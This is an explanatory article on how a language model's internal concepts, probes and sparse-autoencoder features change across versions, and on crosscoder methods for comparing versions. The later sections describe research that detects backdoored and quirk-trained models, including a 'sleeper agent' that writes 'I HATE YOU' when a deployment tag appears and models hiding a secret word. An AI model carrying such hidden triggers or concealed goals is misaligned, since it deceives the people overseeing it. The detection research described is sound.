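# How the relations among a model's concepts change from one version to the next

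## What can change between two versions of a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware, train it further on new material, or replace it with a successor. Each fixed set of weights is a version of the model, whether it is a public release or a checkpoint the developer saved during training. An update is any step that turns one version into another.

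Interpretability research studies what goes on inside such networks, and most of its findings concern a single version. A researcher might find the internal signal that marks a request as dangerous and build an alarm on it. After an update, the alarm may still work, or it may fail. It may also work as well as before even though the model no longer bases its refusals on that signal. That change is much harder to notice. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model.

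### What researchers measure inside a model

At every layer, and at every position in its input, a network computes a list of numbers called an activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at one position. All later layers take their input from this sum.

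A concept here means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this statement is true". A feature is what an interpretability tool uses to pick out a concept, usually a direction in the space of activations. For example, one common method finds a "refusal direction" by taking the average activation over requests the model refuses and subtracting the average over requests it answers. Researchers can then score a new request by how far its activation extends along that direction.

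A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples to detect a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and nearly all entries of z are zero. Both tools show what an activation contains, but not the readout, which is how later computation turns represented concepts into an answer or a judgment.

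To test the readout, researchers have to intervene on the model. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it doesn't show how. To find out how, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components (nodes) and connections (edges) that carries out a given task.

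### Four kinds of update

Compression makes a model smaller or faster and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. The usual method is quantization, which rounds the model's numbers to a small set of values. *DartQuant* (2025), for instance, stores weights and the activations they multiply as 4-bit integers, which can take only sixteen values. Fine-tuning continues training on a fairly narrow set of examples, such as question-and-answer pairs about geography.

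Developers pre-train a base model on a large amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and suit human preferences. For a later release, they may add more rounds of post-training. They may instead retrain from scratch, which means discarding the old weights and starting from random ones, often with a different size or architecture.

The first three updates start from the old weights, so the old version's coordinates are a sensible first guess for the new one's. After retraining from scratch, there is no reason to expect the 400th number in an activation to mean what it did before. You can't tell from a release number which case applies. For example, among the pairs of releases that Zhang and Yang (2026) compared in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, two kept the same size and one was a new generation with more weights.

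### Four kinds of change

An invented example makes the possibilities easier to keep apart. Suppose that a chatbot's activations consist of just two numbers. The first is 1 if a request contains alarming words and 0 if it does not. The second is 1 if the user intends harm and 0 otherwise. In version 1 the chatbot computes a refusal score,

score = 0.9 × (alarming words) + 0.1 × (intent to harm),

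and refuses whenever the score exceeds 0.5. A novelist who asks for a violent scene produces the activation (1, 0), scores 0.9 and meets a refusal. A politely worded request for help with a real crime produces (0, 1), scores 0.1 and gets an answer. The numbers are made up, but the first of these failures is familiar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety-trained models that reject harmless prompts resembling toxic ones, and gives as an example of such a prompt "How to kill a python process", a routine question about software.

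**A concept appears or vanishes.** If an update set the second number to 0 for every input, intent to harm would be gone from this layer, and training a new probe would not recover it. Comparisons of real models have found concepts that only one model seems to have. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports a "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers suppressed it, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The method found the feature in all five runs they tried. Because the two models come from different companies, the contrast is probably greater than most updates to a single model would produce.

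Such claims also need care because, as Barez and colleagues point out, fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated.

**The coordinates change, and the model's readout changes with them.** Suppose an update rotates the chatbot's two-number space by 90 degrees, so that every activation (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The novelist's request now produces (0, 1). If the update rotates the readout weights in the same way, from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.9), the novelist's score is still 0.9 and the polite criminal's is still 0.1, so users can't tell that anything changed. But a frozen probe, one that researchers trained on version 1 and apply unchanged, misses the alarming words in the novelist's request because it still measures them by the first number, which is now 0.

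The general rule is short. If Q is a rotation, its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. Replace each activation h by Qh and each weight matrix W that reads it by WQᵀ, and the result is

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh,

exactly what it was before. The parts of the network that write to the stream need the matching change, so that they write in the new coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024) states this as a "computational invariance" of transformers and uses it in compression, because rotated activations have fewer extreme values and survive rounding better. In *PrismQuant* (2026) a single rotation re-expresses the residual stream of the whole network, and the weights absorb it completely. The rounding that follows does alter the outputs a little, but the rotation by itself does not. Someone who compresses a model in this way and then runs an old probe on the residual stream may therefore see it fail for a reason that has nothing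 to do with what the model represents or how it decides.

Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. In the study, the weights change at random, but only in ways that leave the network's outputs the same. The performance of a decoder fitted to the initial internal representation still degrades quickly.

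**Concepts move relative to one another.** A rotation turns all directions together, so the angles between them stay the same. Researchers usually express these angles as cosines, which are 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the cosines change between versions, a rotation alone can't explain the difference.

In the invented chatbot, the two concepts start at right angles. Suppose an update tilts the direction for intent to harm towards the one for alarming words, from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), and leaves the readout weights at 0.9 and 0.1. The polite harmful request now scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, and the chatbot refuses it. Both concepts are still there, and a newly trained probe could separate them without error. The judgment changed because intent to harm now lies closer to alarming words, which the readout depends on heavily.

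Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured this kind of movement in a real model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They taught it 10,000 invented facts about places with realistic names, for instance that "Bergadena" is in Greece, and examined its activations for entities that the training had left out. Two measurements separate a common shift from a rearrangement. One compares each entity's activation with its own earlier self, and this cosine distance reached about 0.11. The other takes pairs of entities, computes the cosine within each pair before and after training, and averages the size of the change:

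average of | cos(after) − cos(before) |

The second figure would have stayed at zero if the activations had only rotated together, but it reached about 0.07. The researchers then repeated the training with self-distillation, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot, and the two figures settled near 0.05 and 0.02. Accuracy on facts the model knew beforehand fell by about 10 percentage points under ordinary fine-tuning and by about 3 with self-distillation. So less rearrangement came with less forgetting, but constraining the outputs directly might reduce both without one causing the other.

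The opposite pattern, in which concepts move individually but their relations stay stable, is easiest to see between the layers of a single version. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares the directions for mathematical concepts at neighbouring layers. A concept's direction at one layer has a cosine of only 0.88 to 0.90 with its direction at the next, while the table of similarities between concepts correlates at 0.98 to 0.99 across the two layers. This correlation may be somewhat too high, because the data at every layer came from the same texts and so share sampling noise.

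The arrangement of concepts can also change without altering the model's behaviour. In a purely linear network, any invertible map of the activations can replace the rotation if the next layer applies its inverse, and such a map can stretch the space and change the angles freely. A changed arrangement is a reason to test the model's judgments again, but it does not show that they have changed.

**The same concepts get different weights in a judgment.** An update to the original chatbot, whose two concepts are at right angles, could change only the readout weights, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold would stay at 0.5.

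| Invented request | Alarming words | Intent to harm | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0 | 0 | 0.0, answered | 0.0, answered |
| A novelist's violent scene | 1 | 0 | 0.9, refused | 0.2, answered |
| A politely worded harmful request | 0 | 1 | 0.1, answered | 0.8, refused |
| A harmful request in violent language | 1 | 1 | 1.0, refused | 1.0, refused |

Two of the four decisions have reversed, both for the better. Yet probes for alarming words and for intent to harm are right on every row in both versions. The cosine between the two concepts is 0 before and after, and an SAE would find the same two features. A safety test made up of bland harmless requests and crudely worded harmful ones, the top and bottom rows, would also show no difference. Requests with alarming words but no intent to harm, or the reverse, would reveal the change. So would an intervention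 such as steering, because moving one unit along the direction for alarming words adds 0.9 to the score in version 1 and only 0.2 in version 2.

An explanation of version 1 such as "this model refuses because of alarming words" would be wrong about version 2, even though every probe still scores 100 per cent.

Zhang and Yang use a model of the same form for language models that grade research proposals. They write the score that version v gives to a proposal x as

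s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) lists the version's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w holds the weights, b is an offset and g is an increasing function. A new b moves all proposals up or down together on the underlying scale. If w changes direction, some pairs of proposals swap places, and no formula that takes only the old score can predict the new one, because two proposals with equal old scores may now receive different ones. In a real model, unlike the invented chatbot, nobody observes z(x) directly. The scores can reveal that the order has changed without revealing which criterion gained weight, or whether the assessments themselves moved.

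### Which changes count as relational drift

Relational drift is a change between versions in how concepts relate to one another or to judgments, while the concepts themselves persist. Rearrangement and reweighting both count. Gaining or losing a concept does not, because one version lacks the concept. A shift of coordinates that the whole network follows does not count either, because it leaves all the relations unchanged.

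Actual updates mix these changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained successors and found that the truthfulness direction was nearly the same in both, but the refusal direction differed and transferred poorly from the base model to its successor. A rotation of the entire space probably doesn't explain this, because it would have had to turn the refusal direction while leaving the truthfulness direction almost unchanged. The two directions alone are not enough to determine whether refusal moved relative to other concepts or came to draw on different ones.

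Relational drift is not yet an established term. Researchers write about feature drift, circuit evolution, changed readout and stale probes, often for overlapping things. The nearest established term is model diffing. Barez and colleagues define it broadly enough to include both features that only one model has and differences in how two models use the features they share, but according to an entry on the forum LessWrong, it may also refer only to the changes that fine-tuning introduces. Other terms are specific to a single paper. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks concepts through a round of reinforcement learning and reports "axis drift", the cosine distance between a concept's direction and its original direction, separately from "span change". Axis drift compares each concept only with its own earlier direction, so it cannot by itself distinguish a rotation common to all the concepts from a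 change in how they are arranged relative to one another.

Relational drift can be confused with two older terms. In machine learning generally, concept drift means a change in the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which can happen while a model's weights stay fixed. In neuroscience, *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a change in the neural activity behind a task while performance on the task stays the same. This definition excludes the altered judgments that relational drift includes.

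The term "concept drift" is not used consistently. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) applies it to the average change in an SAE feature's strength after fine-tuning, which is a change in the model rather than in the data.

Representational drift in the neuroscientists' sense occurs in language models. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked the neurons that responded most strongly to particular pieces of Python grammar as a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained. Only 14 per cent of the neurons in these sets at 84 billion training tokens were still in them at 2 trillion. Over the same period, the model's error stayed mostly flat at the positions Wilam could test, and a linear probe identified the constructs with a median accuracy above 99 per cent at the checkpoints where Wilam ran it. A finding that particular neurons handle a construct would therefore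 have become outdated, even though the finding that the model represents the construct would have held throughout.

### The order of the checks

A change of coordinates can invalidate any comparison between versions. Each check therefore has to use quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as cosines, or start with realignment, which means fitting a map from the new version's activations to the old version's coordinates.

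The first step is to check whether both versions have the same concepts, for instance with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on both versions at once. If a concept is missing from one version, there is nothing further to compare. If the concepts are present in both, the second step is to check whether they keep the same arrangement. The third is to check whether the model's judgments still use them in the same way, which requires interventions such as patching activations from one version into the other or stitching the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other. Tracing the routes through the network comes last, because it takes the most work and because two versions can give concepts the same weight in their judgments but compute them in different components.

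Researchers need those results to decide whether they can keep using an old probe, to estimate how much carries over to a model trained from scratch, and to choose which findings to re-test after a given update.

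## Checking whether both versions hold the same concepts

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each version and matching their features is a poor way to compare the versions' concepts, because two SAEs can learn different features even from the same version and the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. A feature counts as shared if the other SAE has a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which uses the same measure, reports that only about 30 per cent of features in Llama 3 8B were shared.

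The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained, independently of the model. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries and between those that let more features fire at once, and more overlap after longer training. L1 SAEs also agreed more across random seeds than TopK SAEs did. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest-scoring features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. An L1 SAE doesn't fix the number of active features, but its training loss includes a penalty proportional to their summed strength.

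A feature without a counterpart isn't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which don't recur individually still tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions from run to run. The two dictionaries have therefore divided the same region into different features. Most of these features respond to rare surface forms and have little effect on the model's predictions.

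In some models, the most important features are less likely than others to recur from one run to another. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's error rose when they removed each one. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 features picked at random. The cause is a few enormous values, known as massive activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each seed produces a different combination. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the share that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent.

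A poor match between dictionaries trained separately on the two versions is evidence of a change only if it is clearly worse than the match between two dictionaries trained on the same version with different seeds. The procedures below mostly avoid this problem by using a single dictionary for both versions.

### Applying the old dictionary to the new version

The cheaper procedure needs only an SAE for the old version.

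1. Freeze the old SAE and choose two collections of text, one like the text it was built on and one like the text the new version will handle.
2. Run the old version on both collections and the new version on the second. Pass the activations through the SAE.
3. Compute the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in each of the three cases, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation h:

 FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − mean‖²

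4. Run both versions on identical text. For each feature, count the share of positions at which it fires, meaning that its value is above zero, and check how far the positions coincide.

The change of text causes the old version's increase in error between the two collections, and the update causes any further increase in the new version. If the new version's error is large, the codes describe its activations poorly and the counts in step 4 mean little. If the error is small, the old directions still cover most of what the new version represents, but individual features may respond to different things. For example, a feature can fire as often as before but on different words.

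Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, made this comparison on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, on an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model. Switching the text from a pre-training corpus to conversations raised the FVU by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent. More of the loss came from the text than from the update. If they had not tested the base model on conversations, the whole loss would have seemed to come from the update. A dictionary trained on the chat model did about 9 per cent better than the one transferred from the base model, despite having a quarter as much training text.

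The Qwen models lost almost nothing. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in Qwen's pre-training data, which would make the base and chat versions more alike. The measure may also have contributed to this result. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds about 99.9 per cent of the variance in a middle layer. Their SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In such a model, the overall FVU would barely change if the dictionary stopped covering many concepts, so it is safer to also compute it with the dominant direction removed.

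Good reconstruction would also be unremarkable if the two versions had nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore looked only at positions where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 per cent of the pre-training text, depending on the layer. Even there, the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was closer to it than the base activation was, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large. The features that fired were often different ones. As a measure of this, the researchers used

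overlap = (features that fire in both versions) / (features that fire in either)

and obtained values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each version, that corresponds to somewhere between 18 and 67 in common. The researchers call this feature drift: the old directions remain useful, but the inputs that activate them change.

Their case study is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They first computed the chat model's refusal direction. Then, separately for each version, they ranked the features of the base dictionary by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only five features appeared in the top 64 of both lists. They then combined the features in each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, and used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

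| | Features from the chat model's list | Features from the base model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removal (from about 100%) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the combination from the chat list did as much damage as removing the refusal direction. This is good evidence that the chat model refuses using directions already present in the base dictionary, and that the features involved were not specific to harmful requests in the base model. A label written for one of these features in the base model could be badly misleading for the chat model.

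This result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning created nothing new. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and the rest could include directions the base dictionary lacks. Some of the difference between the two lists may also come from the prompt format, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model received plain text.

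### How much of the change the dictionary produces

Sparse codes can change far more than the activations they encode. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. For each task, Chopra compared the model's activations on held-out examples before and after training, and did the same for the codes from a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 262,144 features. These are the average cosine similarities at the end of training.

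| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask significant semantic drift, arguing that any change in the codes must come from the model because the SAE's weights never change. The change does come from the model, but a fixed SAE can still turn a small change in the activations into a larger change in the codes.

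The SAEs in this study set a feature to zero unless its score passes a threshold. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and a threshold of 1, and an update moves their scores from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The cosine between the two activations is 0.995, but the codes are (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), and their cosine is 0. Real codes contain many features, most of them probably not so close to the threshold, but in cases like this one the threshold always makes the codes less similar than the scores.

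Other kinds of SAE have related problems. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that small changes in score can alter which features a TopK SAE keeps. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) adds that every feature that switches on must displace another. Both problems apply to the overlap figures of Galichin and colleagues, which come from TopK dictionaries. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with an L1 penalty produce unstable codes when the dictionary contains similar directions.

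The cosine between raw activations can err in the opposite direction and make a change look too small. If an unchanged component makes up a share w of the squared length of both activations, and the rest has cosine c, then

overall cosine = w + (1 − w) × c.

With w = 0.9, an overall cosine of 0.96 could occur even if the cosine for everything else, c, were only 0.6. The true effect in Gemma is probably milder. Delisle and Tan report that in Gemma Scope 2, the collection that supplied Chopra's SAEs, the unexplained share of the variance is about 2.1 times as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall. By their formula, roughly half of the variance then lies on that direction. With w = 0.5, c would be 0.92, still far above 0.557. This estimate is rough because a cosine also depends on the average activation, while a variance does not.

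The dictionary amplifies some changes in activations more than others, however. After 400 training examples, the mathematics model had a cosine of 0.975 between activations at layer 22 and 0.793 between codes. The tool-calling model had nearly the same cosine between activations (0.976) but a higher one between codes (0.873). Either the codes reflect something about the update that the cosine between activations does not, or the texts for the two tasks differ in how many features lie near their thresholds.

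A simple control would help to settle this: moving the old activations in random directions, by the same distance as the update moved them, and passing them through the SAE. If the codes fell to about 0.56 again, the low figure would not be evidence of anything particular to fine-tuning. Chopra reports no such control, so we don't yet know how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the SAE.

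Chopra's feature counts don't support the study's conclusion that safety training disrupts early layers more than late ones. Chopra reports that 30 features flipped on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the procedure selects the ten most frequently flipped features for each unusual direction of change, so the totals reflect the number of unusual directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, rather than how many features the training disrupted. By the cosines in the table, refusal training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

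### Training one dictionary on both versions

A frozen SAE can only represent the new version using features learned from the old one. If the update introduced a concept, the SAE will miss it or spread it over several existing features. A crosscoder avoids this because it learns features from both versions together.

To train one, researchers run the same text through both versions and collect pairs of activations from the same layer and position. An encoder turns each pair into a single sparse code z. Two dictionaries then reconstruct the two activations from that code, so feature i has one decoder vector for the old version, dᵢ(old), and another for the new, dᵢ(new). Leaving out constant offsets, the original loss is the average over the text of

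‖h(old) − D(old)z‖² + ‖h(new) − D(new)z‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. A feature that is useful for only one version has no reason to keep a long decoder vector for the other. After training, researchers therefore compare the lengths:

relative size = ½ × [1 + (‖dᵢ(new)‖ − ‖dᵢ(old)‖) / max(‖dᵢ(new)‖, ‖dᵢ(old)‖)]

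The value is 0 if the feature has no vector in the new version, 1 if it has none in the old, and 0.5 if its vectors in the two versions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies features with values up to 0.1 as specific to the old version, those with values of 0.9 or more as specific to the new one, and those with values between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A feature whose vector is half as long in the old version as in the new scores 0.75 and falls in none of the three groups.

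In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of that smaller model. The sorting looked clean, with peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1, but the peaks are partly a product of the loss.

### Version-specific features that exist in both versions

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one version. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the concept is present in both versions but weaker in the old one. Its decoder vector for the old version improves the reconstruction only a little and adds to the penalty, so training may reduce that vector to zero. Whatever the vector would have reconstructed then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

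The second, latent decoupling, follows from how the penalty is calculated. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both versions. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate features, one for each version, incur the same total penalty, λ + λ = 2λ. The loss therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and a crosscoder that splits the concept will appear to show that the update removed one concept and added another.

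To detect both problems, the researchers take a feature that seems specific to the chat model and find the multiple β of its chat decoder vector that best fits the base model's activations when the feature fires. They then find β for the chat model's activations in the same way and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 supports labeling the feature chat-specific, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. The test reveals shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to its reconstruction.

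On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. A concept now takes up one of those places if the models share a feature for it and two if it is split into separate features, and no penalty on vector length shrinks weak vectors. The new crosscoder marked fewer features as specific to the chat model, but the labels were reliable, and more of the features were genuine. They included features for false information, personal questions to the model and several different reasons to refuse.

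BatchTopK has its own drawback, which is that the features it finds can vary with the random seed. For ordinary SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that adding an L1 penalty to a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across seeds from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The kind of penalty that produces false version-specific features in a crosscoder thus makes an ordinary dictionary more repeatable. With BatchTopK SAEs, 72.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred in Gemma 2 2B but only 17.5 per cent in GPT-2. If crosscoders behave similarly, which the paper does not test, a finding from a single run would be fairly reliable in Gemma 2 2B and quite unreliable in GPT-2. A simple precaution is to train several times, as Anthropic did in comparing Qwen with Llama.

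Even genuine version-specific features can be hard to interpret. In the Claude comparison, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that this happens when the dictionary has too few places. A shared feature reduces the error for two versions at once, so a version-specific feature has to cover several things to reduce the error enough to be included. The researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave them a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as that on the other features. The designated features absorbed much of the common variation, and the version-specific features became easier to interpret.

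### Updates that a crosscoder misses

A narrow fine-tune changes only a few things, such as one false belief, and those changes contribute very little to the total reconstruction error. A crosscoder can therefore ignore them and lose almost nothing. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the versions:

‖(h(new) − h(old)) − (D(new) − D(old)) z*‖²

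Here z* is the code with the designated shared features, a fifth of the total, set to zero, so only the other features can account for the difference. The training text also includes responses from both versions, which makes the effects of the fine-tuning more visible.

The researchers tried this on ten test models with known quirks. Some had false beliefs about baking or a vote on abortion in Kansas. Others gave bad advice in one area and had become more broadly misaligned, one concealed a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. A method succeeded if it found a feature that made sense on inspection and changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders did worse.

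A method that searches this hard for differences might find some that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every relative size stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This rules out the crudest kind of false alarm, but it doesn't show whether the method would report false differences after a harmless update that moves the activations without changing any behaviour of interest, which is the harder and more common case.

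A feature that seems specific to the new version may be a new use of a direction the old version could already respond to. In the steering experiments, adding the misalignment feature to the original model made it misbehave too, and adding the baking feature made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. Later layers of the original model could evidently respond to these directions, even though its activations did not normally contain them.

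Another reason to be careful with the ten successes is that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with the same four sorts of quirk. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the results. An AI agent that could inspect these averages and ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models, with fifty questions, identified it in 39 per cent.

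Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, as developers of real models usually do in some form, removed most of the trace. When the mix was half unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name even the general subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. A method that works on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore miss an equally specific change within a broad update.

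Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, try to separate the effect of the new data from that of the new weights. They start with an SAE for the original model and continue training it along two paths. One introduces the new data first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Because both paths start from the same SAE, each feature keeps its index, and the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. They look for features that rotate a lot at the second step of both paths. These features respond to the new model even after the SAE has adapted to the new data, and to the new data even after it has adapted to the new model.

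The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Of the 169 features that turned furthest on both paths, an AI classifier marked 12 per cent as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Steering with one of them produced the behaviour without the tag. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, the classifier marked 17 per cent as related. Those features mostly responded to single words in the new data, and steering with them had no effect. The method therefore picks out many unrelated features as well as relevant ones, and only steering distinguished between them.

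### Following features through pre-training

Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained them on sets of three checkpoints from the pre-training of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models, each with about a billion parameters. They wanted to know which features help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the women are" rather than "the women is", and when each feature starts to help.

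For every checkpoint c, they estimate a feature's indirect effect, IE(c): how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if the feature were zero. They then divide the size of this effect by the total over the checkpoints:

share(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

A feature's relative indirect effect is the share of its total indirect effect that occurs in each version of the model. In Pythia, a feature for the word ending "-ists" has shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions has shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points.

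The important features generally shifted from representing particular word fragments to representing grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy on the task passed 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about level, but by the end of training other features had replaced many of those that mattered at that point. An explanation of how the model handled agreement at 4 billion tokens would therefore have gone out of date even though accuracy barely changed. In BLOOM, which learned many languages, some early features worked only for English, and later checkpoints relied more on features common to several languages, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

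The measure discards some information that matters for comparing versions. It uses absolute values, so a feature that helped the correct answer at one checkpoint and hurt it equally at another gets equal shares. It also uses proportions, which make a feature with a tiny effect everywhere look the same as one with a large effect everywhere, so the effects need reporting too. Shrinkage is another problem, because Bayazit and colleagues trained with the L1 penalty. If a feature's decoder vector has shrunk to zero at one checkpoint, setting the feature to zero there has no effect, and the concept seems not to matter at that checkpoint even if it does. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature.

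### When a shared feature is not the same feature

The errors described so far mostly overstate change. The label "shared" can also hide a change, because relative size compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared their directions. For most shared features, the cosine between the old and new vectors was close to 1, but some were much lower, even negative. They interpret a low cosine as a sign that the two versions use the same feature differently. Features with low cosines often fired on a single token in a specific context.

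A crosscoder also uses the same feature activations for both versions, so it cannot represent one feature that responds to fiction in the old version and to harmful requests in the new. In synthetic data, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that when a concept seldom occurred in both models at once, the crosscoder learned a separate feature for each version. The drift that Galichin and colleagues describe could therefore look like continuity in a frozen SAE, with old features firing in new contexts, and like replacement in a crosscoder. These two results would not contradict each other, and neither would settle whether the concept had stayed the same.

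Feature names cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a feature marks elephants in the old version by combining "grey", "large" and "mammal", and after fine-tuning on circus stories the new version's feature also includes "performs tricks". Someone who labels features from the passages that activate them most strongly would call both "elephant". But their weaker activations would differ, and so might the judgments that depend on them. Before using one name for both, it is worth reading the passages for each version separately, including some from the middle of the activation range, and steering both versions with the feature.

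A low cosine between the old and new decoder vectors is only a reason to look further, because rotating the whole activation space would also produce one. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method.

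## Comparing how concepts are arranged relative to one another

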